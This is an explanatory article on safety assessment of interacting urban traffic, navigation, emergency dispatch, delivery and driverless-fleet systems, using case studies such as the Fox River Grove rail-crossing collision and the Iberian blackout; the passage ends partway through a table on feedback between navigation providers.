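# How City Traffic, Delivery and Emergency Systems Fail When They Optimise Together, and How to Assure Their Safety

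## The systems that share a city's streets and what each one optimises

Urban traffic management divides limited road space among vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and software now does much of this work. Traffic signals set their own green times, navigation apps choose drivers' routes, dispatch software proposes which ambulance to send, logistics software plans delivery rounds, and fleet operators' computers assign driverless taxis to passengers. These systems all act on the same streets, but different organisations own them and usually test them one at a time.

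A combination of systems can fail even when each one works as its designers intended. To judge whether the combination is safe, we first need to know what each system measures, what it decides and how often, and what it tries to minimise. We start with traffic signals because they set the conditions for everything else on the road.

### How a signalled junction works

A computer called the controller, housed in a roadside cabinet, switches the lights. Its basic unit is the phase. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), a standard US reference, defines a phase as a timing unit for one or more movements, such as the straight-ahead traffic on the main road. The cycle length is the time the controller takes to run once through all its phases. The split is the part of the cycle that one phase receives, including the yellow and the short red interval that clear the junction before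 conflicting traffic moves. The offset is the time between a junction's main green and a reference clock it shares with its neighbours. Engineers can choose offsets so that vehicles released by one green reach the next junction during its green, which is called coordination.

To use invented but ordinary figures, suppose a junction has one lane on each approach and a 90-second cycle, with 50 seconds for the main road and 40 for the side street. Clearing intervals use 6 seconds of each split, leaving the main road 44 seconds of green and the side street 34. A queue discharges at roughly one vehicle every two seconds, so the main road can pass 22 vehicles a cycle, or 880 an hour, and the side street 17, or 680 an hour. If the next junction on the main road is 300 metres away, a vehicle at 50 km/h reaches it in about 22 seconds, so the signal there should turn green about 22 seconds after the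 first.

Pedestrians need enough time to cross, which limits how far engineers can change these numbers. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, gives the example of a 45-foot crossing, which gets at least 20 seconds under the city's standards regardless of how much traffic moves alongside it.

### Fixed plans, vehicle-actuated control and adaptive control

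Fixed-time signals follow stored plans, which engineers derive from traffic counts. Most signals store several plans, with different cycles, splits and offsets for different periods of the day, according to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). The plans become outdated as traffic changes.

Vehicle-actuated signals use detectors, usually wire loops under the road surface. A waiting vehicle triggers a green phase, and further arrivals extend it until a gap appears in the traffic or the green reaches its maximum length. Both fixed-time and actuated signals can run alone or in coordination with neighbouring signals.

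Adaptive signal control recalculates green times from live measurements instead of following a stored timetable. According to a survey of adaptive systems by the National Academies, engineers in the early 1970s believed they could store many plans and have a computer select whichever one matched the traffic. Adaptive control grew out of the poor results of trials of this method, most prominently one in Washington, D.C. By the time the signals had moved from one plan to another, the traffic had often changed again, and the transition itself disrupted the flow. Switching more often matched plans to traffic more closely in theory, but the signals could then spend most of their time in transition.

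Australian and British engineers responded with the two systems that became the most widely used:

- SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, measures at the stop line how fully vehicles use each green, and adjusts the timings from cycle to cycle.
- SCOOT, the Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique, uses detectors further upstream to predict the queue that will form, and makes small, frequent changes of a few seconds.

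Surtrac, a later system from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, does not use a common cycle. Each junction's computer schedules the vehicles its own detectors have picked up, revises the schedule every few seconds and sends the expected outflow to neighbouring junctions. All of these systems mainly reduce delay and stops for the traffic they can detect, and they do not account for vehicles queued beyond the last detector.

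Google's Green Light only gives advice. It infers a junction's existing signal timings from the movement of phones that run Google Maps, then recommends a small change, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. City engineers accept or reject the recommendation. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, the engineers receive an analysis of a change's effect about two weeks after it is made.

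### Routes, ambulances, parcels and driverless cars

Route guidance is advice from an app, a sign or a fleet's own software on which road to take. Google Maps predicts traffic by combining live information from its users with historical data, some of it from governments (Wang, 2026, *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*). The software handles each trip separately, looking for the route with the lowest predicted travel time or something close to it, and it can revise the choice on the way. In *The power of collaboration*, Google engineers Arora and Kreidieh (2026) write that all the leading navigation products route vehicles individually and that none yet optimises across the whole system. The software therefore gives no direct weight to the delay that one driver's route adds to everybody else's journey.

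Computer-aided dispatch software records emergency calls, tracks crews, and proposes or chooses which crew to send. Its inputs are the address and urgency of the call, the position and status of each crew, and an estimate of travel time. It runs again whenever a call arrives or a crew becomes free. The usual aim is a short response time for the most urgent calls, so an error in the travel-time estimate can lead the software to select the wrong crew even when the other inputs are correct.

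Delivery routing software assigns parcels to vans and puts the stops in order. It minimises cost, which depends mostly on distance, driver hours and the number of vans, while keeping within each van's capacity and meeting promised delivery times. Parcel carriers typically plan their rounds before the vans leave the depot, while hot-food platforms plan continuously. The calculation often leaves out where the driver will actually stop, although this strongly affects road users behind the van.

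A driverless fleet has two layers of software. The driving software in each vehicle processes sensor data many times a second and controls steering and speed. To keep waiting times and empty mileage low, the fleet software matches vehicles to passengers, positions idle vehicles where it predicts demand, and sends vehicles to charge. When the driving software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send questions to remote assistance staff.

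The table shows the typical arrangement. Cities and products differ, so anyone assessing a real combination of systems should fill in the same columns from contracts and system logs.

| System | Usual owner | Objective | Inputs | Update interval | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time signals | City or highway agency | Low delay in typical traffic | Past traffic counts | Plan changes by time of day; new plans every few years | Agency engineers; police at the junction |
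| Vehicle-actuated signals | City or highway agency | Green only where traffic is waiting | Detectors, push buttons | Second by second, within fixed limits | Agency engineers; police at the junction |
| Adaptive signals | City or highway agency, with a supplier's software | Low delay and few stops over a group of junctions | Detectors, cameras, sometimes navigation data | Seconds to minutes | Control-room staff, who can return to stored plans |
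| Green Light | Google; the city owns the signals | Fewer stops | Phone movements | Weeks | City engineers, before and after each change |
| Route guidance | Navigation or vehicle company | Low predicted travel time for each trip | Phone and vehicle positions, past speeds, reported closures | At the start of a trip and during it | The driver, for one trip; the company, for all; the city only by request or by closing a road |
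| Computer-aided dispatch | Ambulance, fire or police service | Short response to urgent calls | Call details, crew position and status, estimated travel times | At each call or change of crew status | The dispatcher |
| Delivery routing | Carrier or delivery platform | Low cost within promised times | Orders, van capacity, expected travel times | Before each round, or continuously | Depot planner or driver |
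| Driverless-fleet software | Fleet operator | Short waits and little empty mileage, within driving-safety limits | Vehicle sensors, maps, ride requests | Many times a second for driving; seconds to minutes for assignment | The operator's staff; police and firefighters only in limited ways |

City traffic staff have direct authority over the signal rows only. For the rest they depend on another organisation's cooperation.

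### What cities run now

Some cities put most of their signals under adaptive control long ago. In an older National Academies survey, Sydney's road agency reported that 3,500 of its 3,800 signals were adaptive, and Los Angeles reported 3,000 of 4,300. But in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, the engineer Aleksandar Stevanovic of the University of Pittsburgh puts the share of US signals in adaptive mode at 4 to 5 percent. That is after more than 20 years of federal research and promotion, which Radin, Chajka-Cadin and colleagues (2018) evaluated in *Adaptive Signal Control*. So in most American cities, rerouted traffic reaches signals that are fixed-time or actuated.

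Green Light has spread faster because it needs no new equipment. It was live in 18 cities in May 2025, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). By July 2026, when Vancouver joined, it was live in about 20, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). Google has also begun work in São Paulo, which has some 6,000 signalled junctions, as Veja's *Google leva IA aos semáforos de São Paulo para tentar reduzir trânsito* reports. The number of junctions in each city is often small. Quebec City, for example, had optimised 13, though Boston has applied recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signals.

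Chinese cities are connecting AI directly to traffic signals. In Shanghai, the traffic police have deployed an AI agent at more than 1,200 junctions, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026). In Beijing's Chaoyang district, 62 junctions have come under a similar system since June 2026. According to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), it uses navigation data, roadside video and road-network data to look for some 30 kinds of traffic event, then generates new timings and sends them to the signals. It also runs an automatic inspection round every 15 to 20 minutes. A system in the Haidian district covers 19 junctions and can lengthen a green by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested, according to People's Daily Online's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026). People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (2026) describes Beijing's AI signal control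 as still a pilot in October 2026.

Data links between different kinds of system are also multiplying. Moscow began passing signal data to navigation services in 2025, according to Petrozavodsk Govorit's *Искусственный интеллект начнет управлять дорожным движением в Москве* (2026). The same article reports the mayor's statement that 70% of the city's signals are connected to AI. In Detroit, drivers receive speed advice based on signal data, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Miovision traffic data helps drivers using AI connected to city-wide networks*. A pilot there lets fire and ambulance vehicles communicate with signals before they arrive, CBS News' *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders get through traffic* (2026) reports. San Jose uses AI for signal priority, which adjusts green times to favour a bus without interrupting the normal signal sequence. Preemption, used for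 trains and emergency vehicles, interrupts that sequence. The city says its buses now run 20% faster, according to Fast Company's *San Jose just made its buses 20% faster*.

### Who measured the benefit

That 20% is the city's own figure for its project, and most published figures are also self-reported. Google says Green Light could reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions by 10%, but Google Research calls these numbers early and bases the emissions estimate on a single type of vehicle. Boston provides a better check because it evaluated its newly retimed junctions with INRIX, a traffic-data company that is independent of Google, though not of the city. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops on average at those junctions. Franklin-Hodge says Boston reversed the changes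 at about a third of locations because they brought no improvement or made matters worse.

The Chinese figures are large and come from the police, the supplier or state media. In Shanghai, speeds reportedly rose by 4.1% at junctions, 14.3% on key roads and 12% in core areas. The reported average delay at Chaoyang's main junctions fell by more than 15%, and speeds at 13 of the Haidian junctions reportedly rose by about 21%. None of these reports describes a comparison with similar streets that kept their old signals. The size of the gain also depends on how the old signals were timed, and the Haidian report contrasts the new system with conventional signals whose timing stays the same for 24 hours. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that his tool cut stops by as much as 30% in a Michigan town largely because the town's fixed timings were out of date.

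Academic figures need the same care because some come from simulations, which a safety assessor should record as forecasts, not observations. *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports trip times 11% shorter at peak hours and 8% shorter off-peak in a study of China's 100 most congested cities. *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* (Critchley, 2025) cites results from Chinese pilot cities and from city-wide simulations.

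All of these results concern speed, delay, stops or emissions. They may well show that a system is useful, but they contain no evidence about collisions or ambulance response times, so they cannot support a claim that the system is safe.

### Separate optimisers on shared roads

"Optimising together" usually means that several optimisers, each with its own objective, act on the same roads at the same time, rather than one computer balancing the needs of a whole city. Joint control exists within one kind of system. Shanghai's police, for example, coordinated 20 junctions around a hospital as a group. Joint control across different kinds of system is much rarer, and Hangzhou's City Brain is the best-known attempt.

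Even within route guidance, joint optimisation is still experimental. Arora and Kreidieh describe a six-month trial in ten US cities in which Google Maps steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city whenever a similar alternative existed. Modified and normal routing alternated daily, which is a stronger test than a before-and-after comparison, although Google was testing its own product. Fewer than 2% of observed trips received different advice. Speeds rose by around 2% on the targeted segments and by around 0.35% over all affected segments, including those that took the diverted traffic. One company can therefore change traffic conditions across a city by changing a small share of its advice, and a signal engineer might see the result without knowing the cause.

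Separate systems are easier to test and to switch off, so the absence of a joint controller is not itself a fault. But somebody has to examine how the systems affect one another, and local optimisers generally do not include that analysis. Green Light, for instance, does no full network-level analysis, and Franklin-Hodge warns that an improvement at one junction can move the queue to another with less room for it.

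### Three ways the combination fails

**Hidden coupling** is a dependence between two systems that appears in neither system's design documents or tests. Suppose that the side street in the earlier example carries 600 vehicles an hour, below its capacity of 680. A nearby motorway slows down, and a navigation app sends another 150 vehicles an hour along the side street. Demand rises to 750, so the queue grows by 70 vehicles an hour. The block behind the junction is 200 metres long and holds about 28 vehicles, and the queue at an ordinary red light already fills 12 of those places. The other 16 fill in about 14 minutes. The queue then blocks the junction behind it (spillback), along with any ambulance that needs to cross there. Neither operator's fault log would contain anything, because the app found a fast route and the signal ran its plan.

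A coupling can involve something people don't usually think of as a traffic system, such as a car park. Xinhua reports that the AI agent traced a recurring jam near Shanghai's Changhai Hospital to cars queuing on the road because the hospital's car park was full.

**Feedback** occurs when a system's action changes the measurements that it or another system acts on next. If the signals in the example are adaptive, they may move five seconds of green from the main road to the side street. Each road then has 39 seconds of green and can pass 780 vehicles an hour. The queue on the side street clears, but one starts to grow on the main road, which carries 800. The app measures faster traffic on the side street and sends more drivers there. Each system is responding to traffic that the other has changed, even though the two exchange no data.

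Such a loop may settle or keep swinging, depending on how strongly and quickly each side reacts. When many drivers receive the same advice, the reaction can be very strong. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) describes how, in 2017, apps repeatedly diverted motorway traffic into the narrow streets of the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, and jammed them. In the experiment reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), almost all the AI agents that received a new message moved onto a road that had been nearly empty.

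**Loss of override** means that nobody can stop, replace or constrain an automatic decision in time to make a difference. The engineer in the example can change the signals but has no control over the app. Fourteen minutes is not long to notice the queue, work out where the traffic is coming from, reach somebody at the navigation company and have the route withdrawn. Automation can also leave fewer people in a position to notice a problem. Shanghai officers who used to adjust signals by hand at peak hours now spend that time on other duties, which normally saves labour but may make it harder to respond when something goes wrong.

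A single incident can involve traffic, delivery and emergency systems, and the checks are ordered by how they build on one another. An assessor first looks for connections that nobody has listed, then tests whether route guidance and signals destabilise each other and how adaptive signals behave with faulty data and overloaded streets. The assessor next checks emergency vehicles at signals, then ambulance dispatch and placement, and then the delivery vans, pavement robots and drones that compete for the remaining space. Driverless fleets are checked for common-cause failure, in which one event stops many vehicles at once. The city can use these results to decide how closely to connect its systems and to judge whether its staff can still take control of them. The last task is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole combination is acceptably safe for a stated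 use.

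## Finding the connections between systems that nobody has listed

The first check is a dependency inventory, a list of every point where one system relies on something another system or organisation controls. Building it one street or junction at a time works better than starting from design documents, which do not show hidden couplings. For each system at each location, the question is what has to stay the same around it for it to keep working safely. The answers usually involve road space, equipment, data, power and communications, or staff.

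### Five kinds of connection

Shared road space is easy to overlook as a connection because nothing electronic passes between the systems. A queue or stopped vehicle in one system physically blocks the other. In March 1993, highway engineers in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, laid out a work zone that made traffic queue at a railway crossing. The crossing gate came down on the bonnet of a petrol tanker waiting there. The driver moved forward, perhaps believing the truck was already on the track, and a passenger train hit it. The driver and five motorists died. The engineers had not adequately considered the queue or the blocked crossing, according to *Collision of Northeast Illinois Regional Commuter Railroad Corporation (METRA) Train* (1996) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

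One device may do jobs for several systems. By January 1995, a single signal controller in Fox River Grove, Illinois, ran the ordinary phases of a junction and kept it coordinated with two neighbouring junctions. It also handled preemption for trains and, separately, for emergency vehicles. Altering one of these functions could change the timing of the others.

Systems can share data as basic as the date from GPS satellites, which few traffic engineers would have thought to list among the inputs to a traffic light. The satellites broadcast a week number that returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or roughly every 20 years. When it reset on 6 April 2019, New York City's own wireless network went down, and the city did not fully restore it until 17 April. The failure affected about ten agencies, according to Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), a rapid review for the city based largely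 on interviews. A timely software update to the GPS component at each radio site would have prevented it, and the federal government had issued a warning about the date a year earlier. Officials lost their connection to the traffic lights at 12,389 junctions, according to Inside GNSS's *GPS Rollover Hamstrings New York City Wireless Network*. The failure also knocked out 40 police licence-plate readers and affected wireless water-meter readers, according to the Associated Press (2019). The mayor said there had been no serious impact.

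Almost all of these systems are connected through power and communications. Signal cabinets, ambulance crews, bus operators and driverless fleets may all depend on the same electricity supply and mobile masts. In San Francisco, for example, a blackout that put out traffic signals also stalled driverless taxis. The inventory should record whether each system has a backup and how many hours it can run without mains power.

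Staff are a shared resource too, and separate plans can count the same people twice. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, local police in Málaga directed traffic at the most important junctions and also patrolled the old town to protect shops. The fire service was freeing people from lifts while also helping to refuel generators at health centres. The city extended shifts and called in more staff to cover this work, according to the city council's own account, *Información sobre la respuesta del Ayuntamiento a la crisis* (Ayuntamiento de Málaga, 2025). If a signal plan relies on police at junctions, it may take reading it alongside the emergency plan to see that both count on the same officers.

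### What to record for each connection

Each entry in the inventory should answer four questions: what passes between the systems, how quickly and for how long, who owns each end, and who must hear about a change before it happens. The timing should be the worst case and should name the events that start and stop the clock. An entry for the railway crossing at Fox River Grove, as it stood in October 1995, could have looked like this:

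| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is sent? | The railway's equipment breaks an electrical circuit as a train approaches, and the junction starts its preemption sequence |
| What is the timing? | The railway provides at least 20 seconds between breaking the circuit and the train's arrival; the junction needs up to 21 seconds to show green to vehicles on the tracks |
| Who owns each end? | Union Pacific owns the crossing equipment; the Illinois Department of Transportation is responsible for the traffic signals, which a contractor maintains |
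| Who must hear of a change? | Both owners, the signal contractor, the state commission that regulates crossings, and operators of long vehicles such as school buses |

The timing entry is enough to show a fault. The junction could need more time than the railway had promised to provide, and nobody had compared the two figures.

The state and the railway had exchanged many documents but read them differently. State engineers took the 25 or 30 seconds mentioned in drawings and letters as the minimum warning. The railway was promising only the legal minimum of 20 seconds, and treated the rest as a buffer for variations in track and train speed. The technician who programmed the signals told investigators that the railway did not supply the warning time in writing. He used test calls and watched when the gates came down.

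### Fox River Grove as a timing budget

On the morning of 25 October 1995, a school bus started across the tracks at Fox River Grove and stopped for a red light on the far side, with about three feet of the bus still in the path of an express commuter train. Seven students died in the collision.

The road layout had lost one safety margin years earlier. Until 1989, about 80 feet separated the nearest rail from the main road, US Route 14. The state then widened the road, which cut the distance to about 45 feet, although the railway had raised safety concerns during planning. The bus was more than 38 feet long and also had to leave room for the pedestrian crossing in front and the overhang of the train behind.

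With so little space, vehicles depended on the signals to let them out. When the railway's equipment detected a train, the junction had to stop the main road and give the side road a green before the train arrived. A timing budget sets the time available for this against the time that each step takes:

| Step | Before October 1994 | At the time of the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian clearance | None, unless somebody had pressed the button | 12 seconds |
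| Yellow for the main road | 4.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Red in all directions | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| **Delay before the track-clearing green** | **6 seconds** | **18 seconds** |
| Railway's warning of a fast train | 20 seconds or more | 20 to 24 seconds |
| **Green before the train arrives** | **14 seconds or more** | **2 to 6 seconds** |
| Time the bus needed | 4.4 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
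| **Margin** | **At least 9.6 seconds** | **Between 2.4 seconds too few and 1.6 to spare** |

Of the 4.4 seconds, an average driver needs 2.56 to notice and react to a changed light, and the bus needs 1.8 to accelerate out of the train's path. When investigators reproduced the train's approach, they recorded 22 seconds of warning. That leaves 4 seconds of green, slightly less than the bus needed. The students' shouts had also drawn the driver's attention to the back of the bus, so even 6 seconds might not have been enough.

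An extra rule in the signal program could lengthen the delay further, to 21 seconds. If the railway's call came within three seconds of the main road turning green, the controller waited another three seconds so that drivers would not see a momentary green. With the minimum warning, the side road would then have turned green one second after the train reached the crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board thought it unlikely that this happened on the day.

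The pedestrian phase had been in the signal program since 1990, but for almost five years it ran only when somebody pressed the button, because the state could not coordinate the three neighbouring junctions. New controllers solved that problem in October 1994, but they also made the phase automatic from 5:45 a.m. to 10 p.m., even when a train was coming. The phase had rarely mattered before, and now it took 12 seconds out of the available time for most of the day. In a survey the village commissioned in May 1996, after the collision, only four pedestrians used the crosswalk in 12 hours. The national traffic control manual already allowed engineers to shorten pedestrian time for an approaching train.

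There were plenty of warnings. Between January and late September 1995, the state's contractor answered 12 maintenance calls about this junction and its neighbour at Lincoln Avenue, some of them about poor synchronisation with the crossing. On 18 September, a train clipped the bumper of a pickup truck. Engineers repaired the faults they found, but each time they found the signal timing "operating as programmed". They checked the timing against the signals' program when they should have checked it against the arrival of the fastest train. On the morning of the collision, the local police chief and a state engineer were parked at the crossing to watch for this problem. They saw the traffic clear in time for two trains. The eastbound one had stopped at the station first, but the next eastbound train was the express, which did not stop there.

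Two weeks earlier, the railway had reduced the warning setting on its equipment from 30 to 25 seconds without telling the state, but the change had little effect on fast trains. The equipment detected trains 3,080 feet from the crossing, a distance that a train at 70 mph covers in 30 seconds. It took about 4 seconds to measure the train's speed and another 0.8 to activate the warning, which left 25.2 seconds even at the 30-second setting. The 25-second setting left 24.2 seconds, only one second less, whereas for a train at 50 mph the change removed five seconds. The Board could not determine whether the state would have reacted if it had known. The lack of notice was still a serious weakness, because neither organisation could have known that the change was harmless without seeing the other's timings.

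After the collision, Illinois removed the pedestrian phase from the train sequence to save time, and had the railway start detecting trains further away, at 3,594 feet, to give more warning. By the same arithmetic, the warning for a train at 70 mph was now about 30 seconds, and the side road had about 24 seconds of green.

Every state then reviewed its own signals with train preemption. Of the 3,360 signals, the states found 52 with too little time and corrected them. The review's notes mention adjustments or upgrades in only three states, with 25 in Minnesota, 24 in Illinois and 3 in Arkansas, which add up to the full 52. The other states, including Texas with 330 such signals, may have had no faults, or they may have looked less closely.

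### The call for recorders

The railway had a recorder at Fox River Grove that could have shown the actual warning times, but it was not working on the day of the accident. The National Transportation Safety Board asked the US Department of Transportation to require recorders for both the railway and the traffic signals at new and improved crossings of this type, and to have engineers use the data in joint inspections. Before the accident, anyone investigating a complaint about a short green light could have used a working recorder to look up how much warning the last express train gave.

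Fourteen years later, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2010–02* (2010) encouraged states and railways to install the recorders but did not require it. Railways already had to test each connection monthly, but in practice they tested only their own circuits, not the traffic signal's response. Highway agencies had no matching national rules, according to a later Federal Highway Administration report on the recorders. The Federal Railroad Administration has since written to the states again, urging them to act on the problem.

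An assessor in another city should therefore not assume that a connection has a recorder, or that one owner's test covers the other owner's equipment. It is worth requiring a recorder in contracts for connections between signals, dispatch software and private fleets. Each side should log when it sent or received a message and what it did next, using synchronised clocks.

### Montgomery County: one computer and 750 junctions

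At Fox River Grove, two working systems failed together at one junction. In Montgomery County, Maryland, the failure of a single part disrupted traffic across the county.

The county's central signal computer crashed just before midnight on 3 November 2009. Staff restarted it, but it had crashed again by 3 a.m. Without the computer to switch them to their rush-hour plans, about 750 signals stayed on their normal timing (The Washington Times, 2009). The lights still kept conflicting traffic apart, but their green times were wrong for the number of cars on the road. Long queues formed on major routes such as Georgia Avenue and Rockville Pike, and the failure added to delays on two interstate highways.

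The recovery took nearly two days. Crews retimed some 200 signals by hand, using reports from bus drivers and a traffic aircraft. The recovery also depended on a retired contractor's knowledge. Engineers tracked the contractor down to check their diagnosis of equipment that was more than 25 years old, according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* (2009).

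County officials said the failure was not a safety issue because the lights had stayed on. This is reasonable if the only concern is collisions at the junctions, but the queues can also delay ambulances. An inventory should cover incorrect signal timing as well as lights going out.

The underlying weakness was in the fallback mode, the simpler way of working that a system enters when its normal mode is unavailable. The signals could run without the central computer, but they could not change to the correct plan for the time of day. The county later fitted 200 junctions with equipment that let them keep time on their own, planned to do the same at 200 more, and brought forward the replacement of the whole system. The state owned about 550 of the roughly 800 signals in the county's network, according to Montgomery County's *Traffic Signal System Modernization* (2014), so the state's roads depended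 on a computer that belonged to the county.

### The Iberian blackout: from the grid to the emergency call

A regional power failure lets us trace a single event through several systems. On 28 April 2025, around half past twelve, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. The grid failure itself resulted from many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections, according to the expert panel report from ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators.

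The Associated Press' *Widespread power outage in Spain, Portugal knocks out subway networks* (2025) reported that the blackout shut down traffic lights and trains and cut phone service. In Málaga, the traffic control centre was working again by seven the next morning, but the last of the city's 469 signalled junctions was not working again until 13:25, about 25 hours after the power failed. The inventory should record how long a system takes to recover, because restoring the electricity does not immediately restore the signals.

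Passengers from the stopped trains needed the roads. In Madrid, 150,000 people were on 230 metro trains when the power failed, and 44 of those trains were in tunnels, according to the Comunidad de Madrid's *Díaz Ayuso agradece a los empleados de Metro su trabajo* (2025). In Málaga, crowds moved from the metro and suburban railway to the bus stops, and the city put about ten extra buses on the airport route. The Ayuntamiento de Málaga says its buses ran normally all day, although many traffic signals on their routes were out. The buses carried 160,000 passengers, more than on a usual Monday.

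Emergency calls failed more gradually. Málaga's direct lines to the local police and fire service did not work properly, so civil protection staff relayed messages between the 112 emergency service and the city's emergency centre. Portugal's communications regulator found that access to 112 was severely restricted from fixed lines but still possible where at least one mobile network was still working, according to the news agency Lusa (2025).

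Mobile coverage depended on batteries, which last between two and eight hours at Portuguese base stations, according to *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, an article from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC. Loss of service peaked six to eight hours after the power failed, the mobile industry association GSMA reports in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*. At that point, customers of the network DIGI were six times as likely to be without service as customers of its competitor MEO. A city that used several operators would have been better protected, but only if it knew how much battery capacity each one had.

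Fuel was another connection. Málaga's bus company had a generator that kept the fuel pumps running at its depot, and police, fire and ambulance vehicles refuelled there. A complete inventory of the ambulance service's connections would therefore have included that depot.

Counts of cases and calls handled can make such a day look better than it was, because they leave out people whose calls never connected. Madrid's 112 centre handled 5,872 cases by ten the next morning, and the region's ambulance service took 4,500 calls, according to the Comunidad de Madrid's *Díaz Ayuso anuncia que ayer y hoy no computarán para las gestiones* (2025). These figures show only that the centres kept working.

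A Portuguese parliamentary group has since recommended at least 72 hours of backup power for critical infrastructure, according to Lusa's *Working group calls for 72-hour energy autonomy after a blackout* (2026). Euronews (2026) reports that the group also wants an overhaul of the emergency services' radio network and public alerts that do not depend on commercial mobile networks.

### Testing the inventory

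An untested inventory records only beliefs about how the systems behave. A joint trial checks them with both owners present and both systems running. For railway crossings, the Federal Railroad Administration recommends a joint trial when the equipment enters service, after any change that could affect the connection, and at least every 12 months. Ideally, the inspectors watch a real train and the real traffic signal.

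They also need to choose the worst time of day. At Fox River Grove, that was when an express train came through during the hours when the pedestrian phase ran automatically. A trial late at night could have shown a green signal after 6 seconds, and nobody would have noticed a problem. After the collision, the state filmed the trains and signals and found that traffic had 10 seconds or less to clear the tracks in 34 of 66 tests.

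The other method is to remove one input at a time. The team writes down what should happen according to the inventory, then disconnects the input and compares the result. Suppose that, according to the inventory of a system like Montgomery County's, each junction will change to its morning plan at 7:00 even without the central computer. To avoid disrupting all 750 junctions, engineers disconnect only a few at 6:30, with staff on site to restore the link. If the old plan is still running at 7:05, the inventory entry is wrong.

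The same approach works for a time signal, a detector, a mobile link or mains power, although riskier tests should be done on a workbench or in a simulator first. Engineers could catch a fault like New York's by feeding a spare receiver a simulated future date. Tests also need to last long enough, because a one-hour power test won't show what happens when a base station's four-hour battery runs out. During each test, the team should record who noticed the loss, how long that took, and whether the system returned to normal by itself.

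### What the inventory will still miss

Some connections between systems exist only in people's habits. The regular driver of the Fox River Grove bus always waited on the near side of the tracks, and so did the usual substitute, but neither had told school officials or other drivers. The driver on the day of the crash had never driven the route. She crossed because she believed the bus had to reach a detector on the far side before the light would change. A wiring diagram would not show that a driver might cross the tracks to reach a detector, but talking to the regular drivers might have revealed it.

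Removing one input at a time also misses failures that happen at the same time by coincidence. On the morning that Montgomery County's signals failed, a separate power failure hit the Washington Metro's headquarters. It silenced station announcements, took down the website and disabled the fareboxes on buses, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Independent Computer Problems Snarl Commuter Travel In Washington, DC Area*. Trains and buses kept running, but commuters who wanted to avoid the roads had less information about them. Testing every pair of failures would take too long, so the assessor has to choose the pairs that would do the most harm. Formal hazard analysis, which is part of the safety case, is a more systematic way to choose them.

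Private companies may also change their software without telling the city. An inventory can name the navigation company and the person to call, but the entry may be out of date within weeks unless a contract or regulation requires the company to report changes. Even a correct entry for an app and a set of adaptive signals records only that they affect the same street, not whether their reactions to each other will die down or grow.

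## Testing whether route guidance and signals drive each other into instability

Adaptive signals and route guidance form a feedback loop because the signals give more green time to the busier road, and guidance sends drivers to the road with more green time. Both also act on old information. A phone can report a road's travel time only after its owner has driven along it, and a driver who accepts the advice may not reach that road for another ten minutes.

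An assessor needs to know whether a disturbance in this loop fades or grows. For two roads, the assessor can work this out with a short calculation and see from it which figures to request from the operators.

### Where drivers settle

Traffic reaches a user equilibrium when no driver would have a shorter journey if only they changed route. It reaches the system optimum when the total travel time of all drivers is as low as possible. Navigation apps that look for each driver's fastest route push traffic towards the user equilibrium. HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a Heidelberg University page, explains that the two states can differ, which makes Braess's paradox possible, where a new road makes everybody's journey longer.

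Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes x/50 minutes when x vehicles use it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 25 minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes.

The city then opens a one-minute link that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. Even with all 1,000 vehicles on it, a narrow stretch takes only 20 minutes, so a narrow stretch plus the link is always faster than a wide stretch. All the drivers take the link, and the journey now takes 20 + 1 + 20 = 41 minutes.

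At the system optimum, only 200 drivers would use the link. They would take 25 minutes and the other 800 would take 37, an average of 34.6. But any of the 800 could save time by switching to the link, so an app that offers each driver the fastest route would move traffic away from the optimum.

These definitions describe where traffic could come to rest. They don't tell an assessor whether it will get there.

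### Two providers that pass alone and fail together

Suppose 1,000 vehicles choose between two identical routes, each of which takes 10 + x/100 minutes when x vehicles use it. At equilibrium, each route carries 500 vehicles and takes 15 minutes. An incident leaves 550 vehicles on route A and 450 on route B, so A takes 15.5 minutes and B takes 14.5.

In a test, a navigation provider responds to each update by moving 60 vehicles to the faster route for every minute of difference in travel time. Route A starts with 550 vehicles, 50 above the equilibrium, and is one minute slower than the other route. The provider moves 60 vehicles, which leaves 490 on route A, 10 below the equilibrium. Route A is now 0.2 minutes faster, so the provider moves 12 vehicles back. A second provider with the same software and the same number of users would also pass this test on its own. If both act on the same data,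 they move a total of 120 vehicles for every minute of difference.

| Update | Deviation on route A with one provider | Deviation on route A with two providers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
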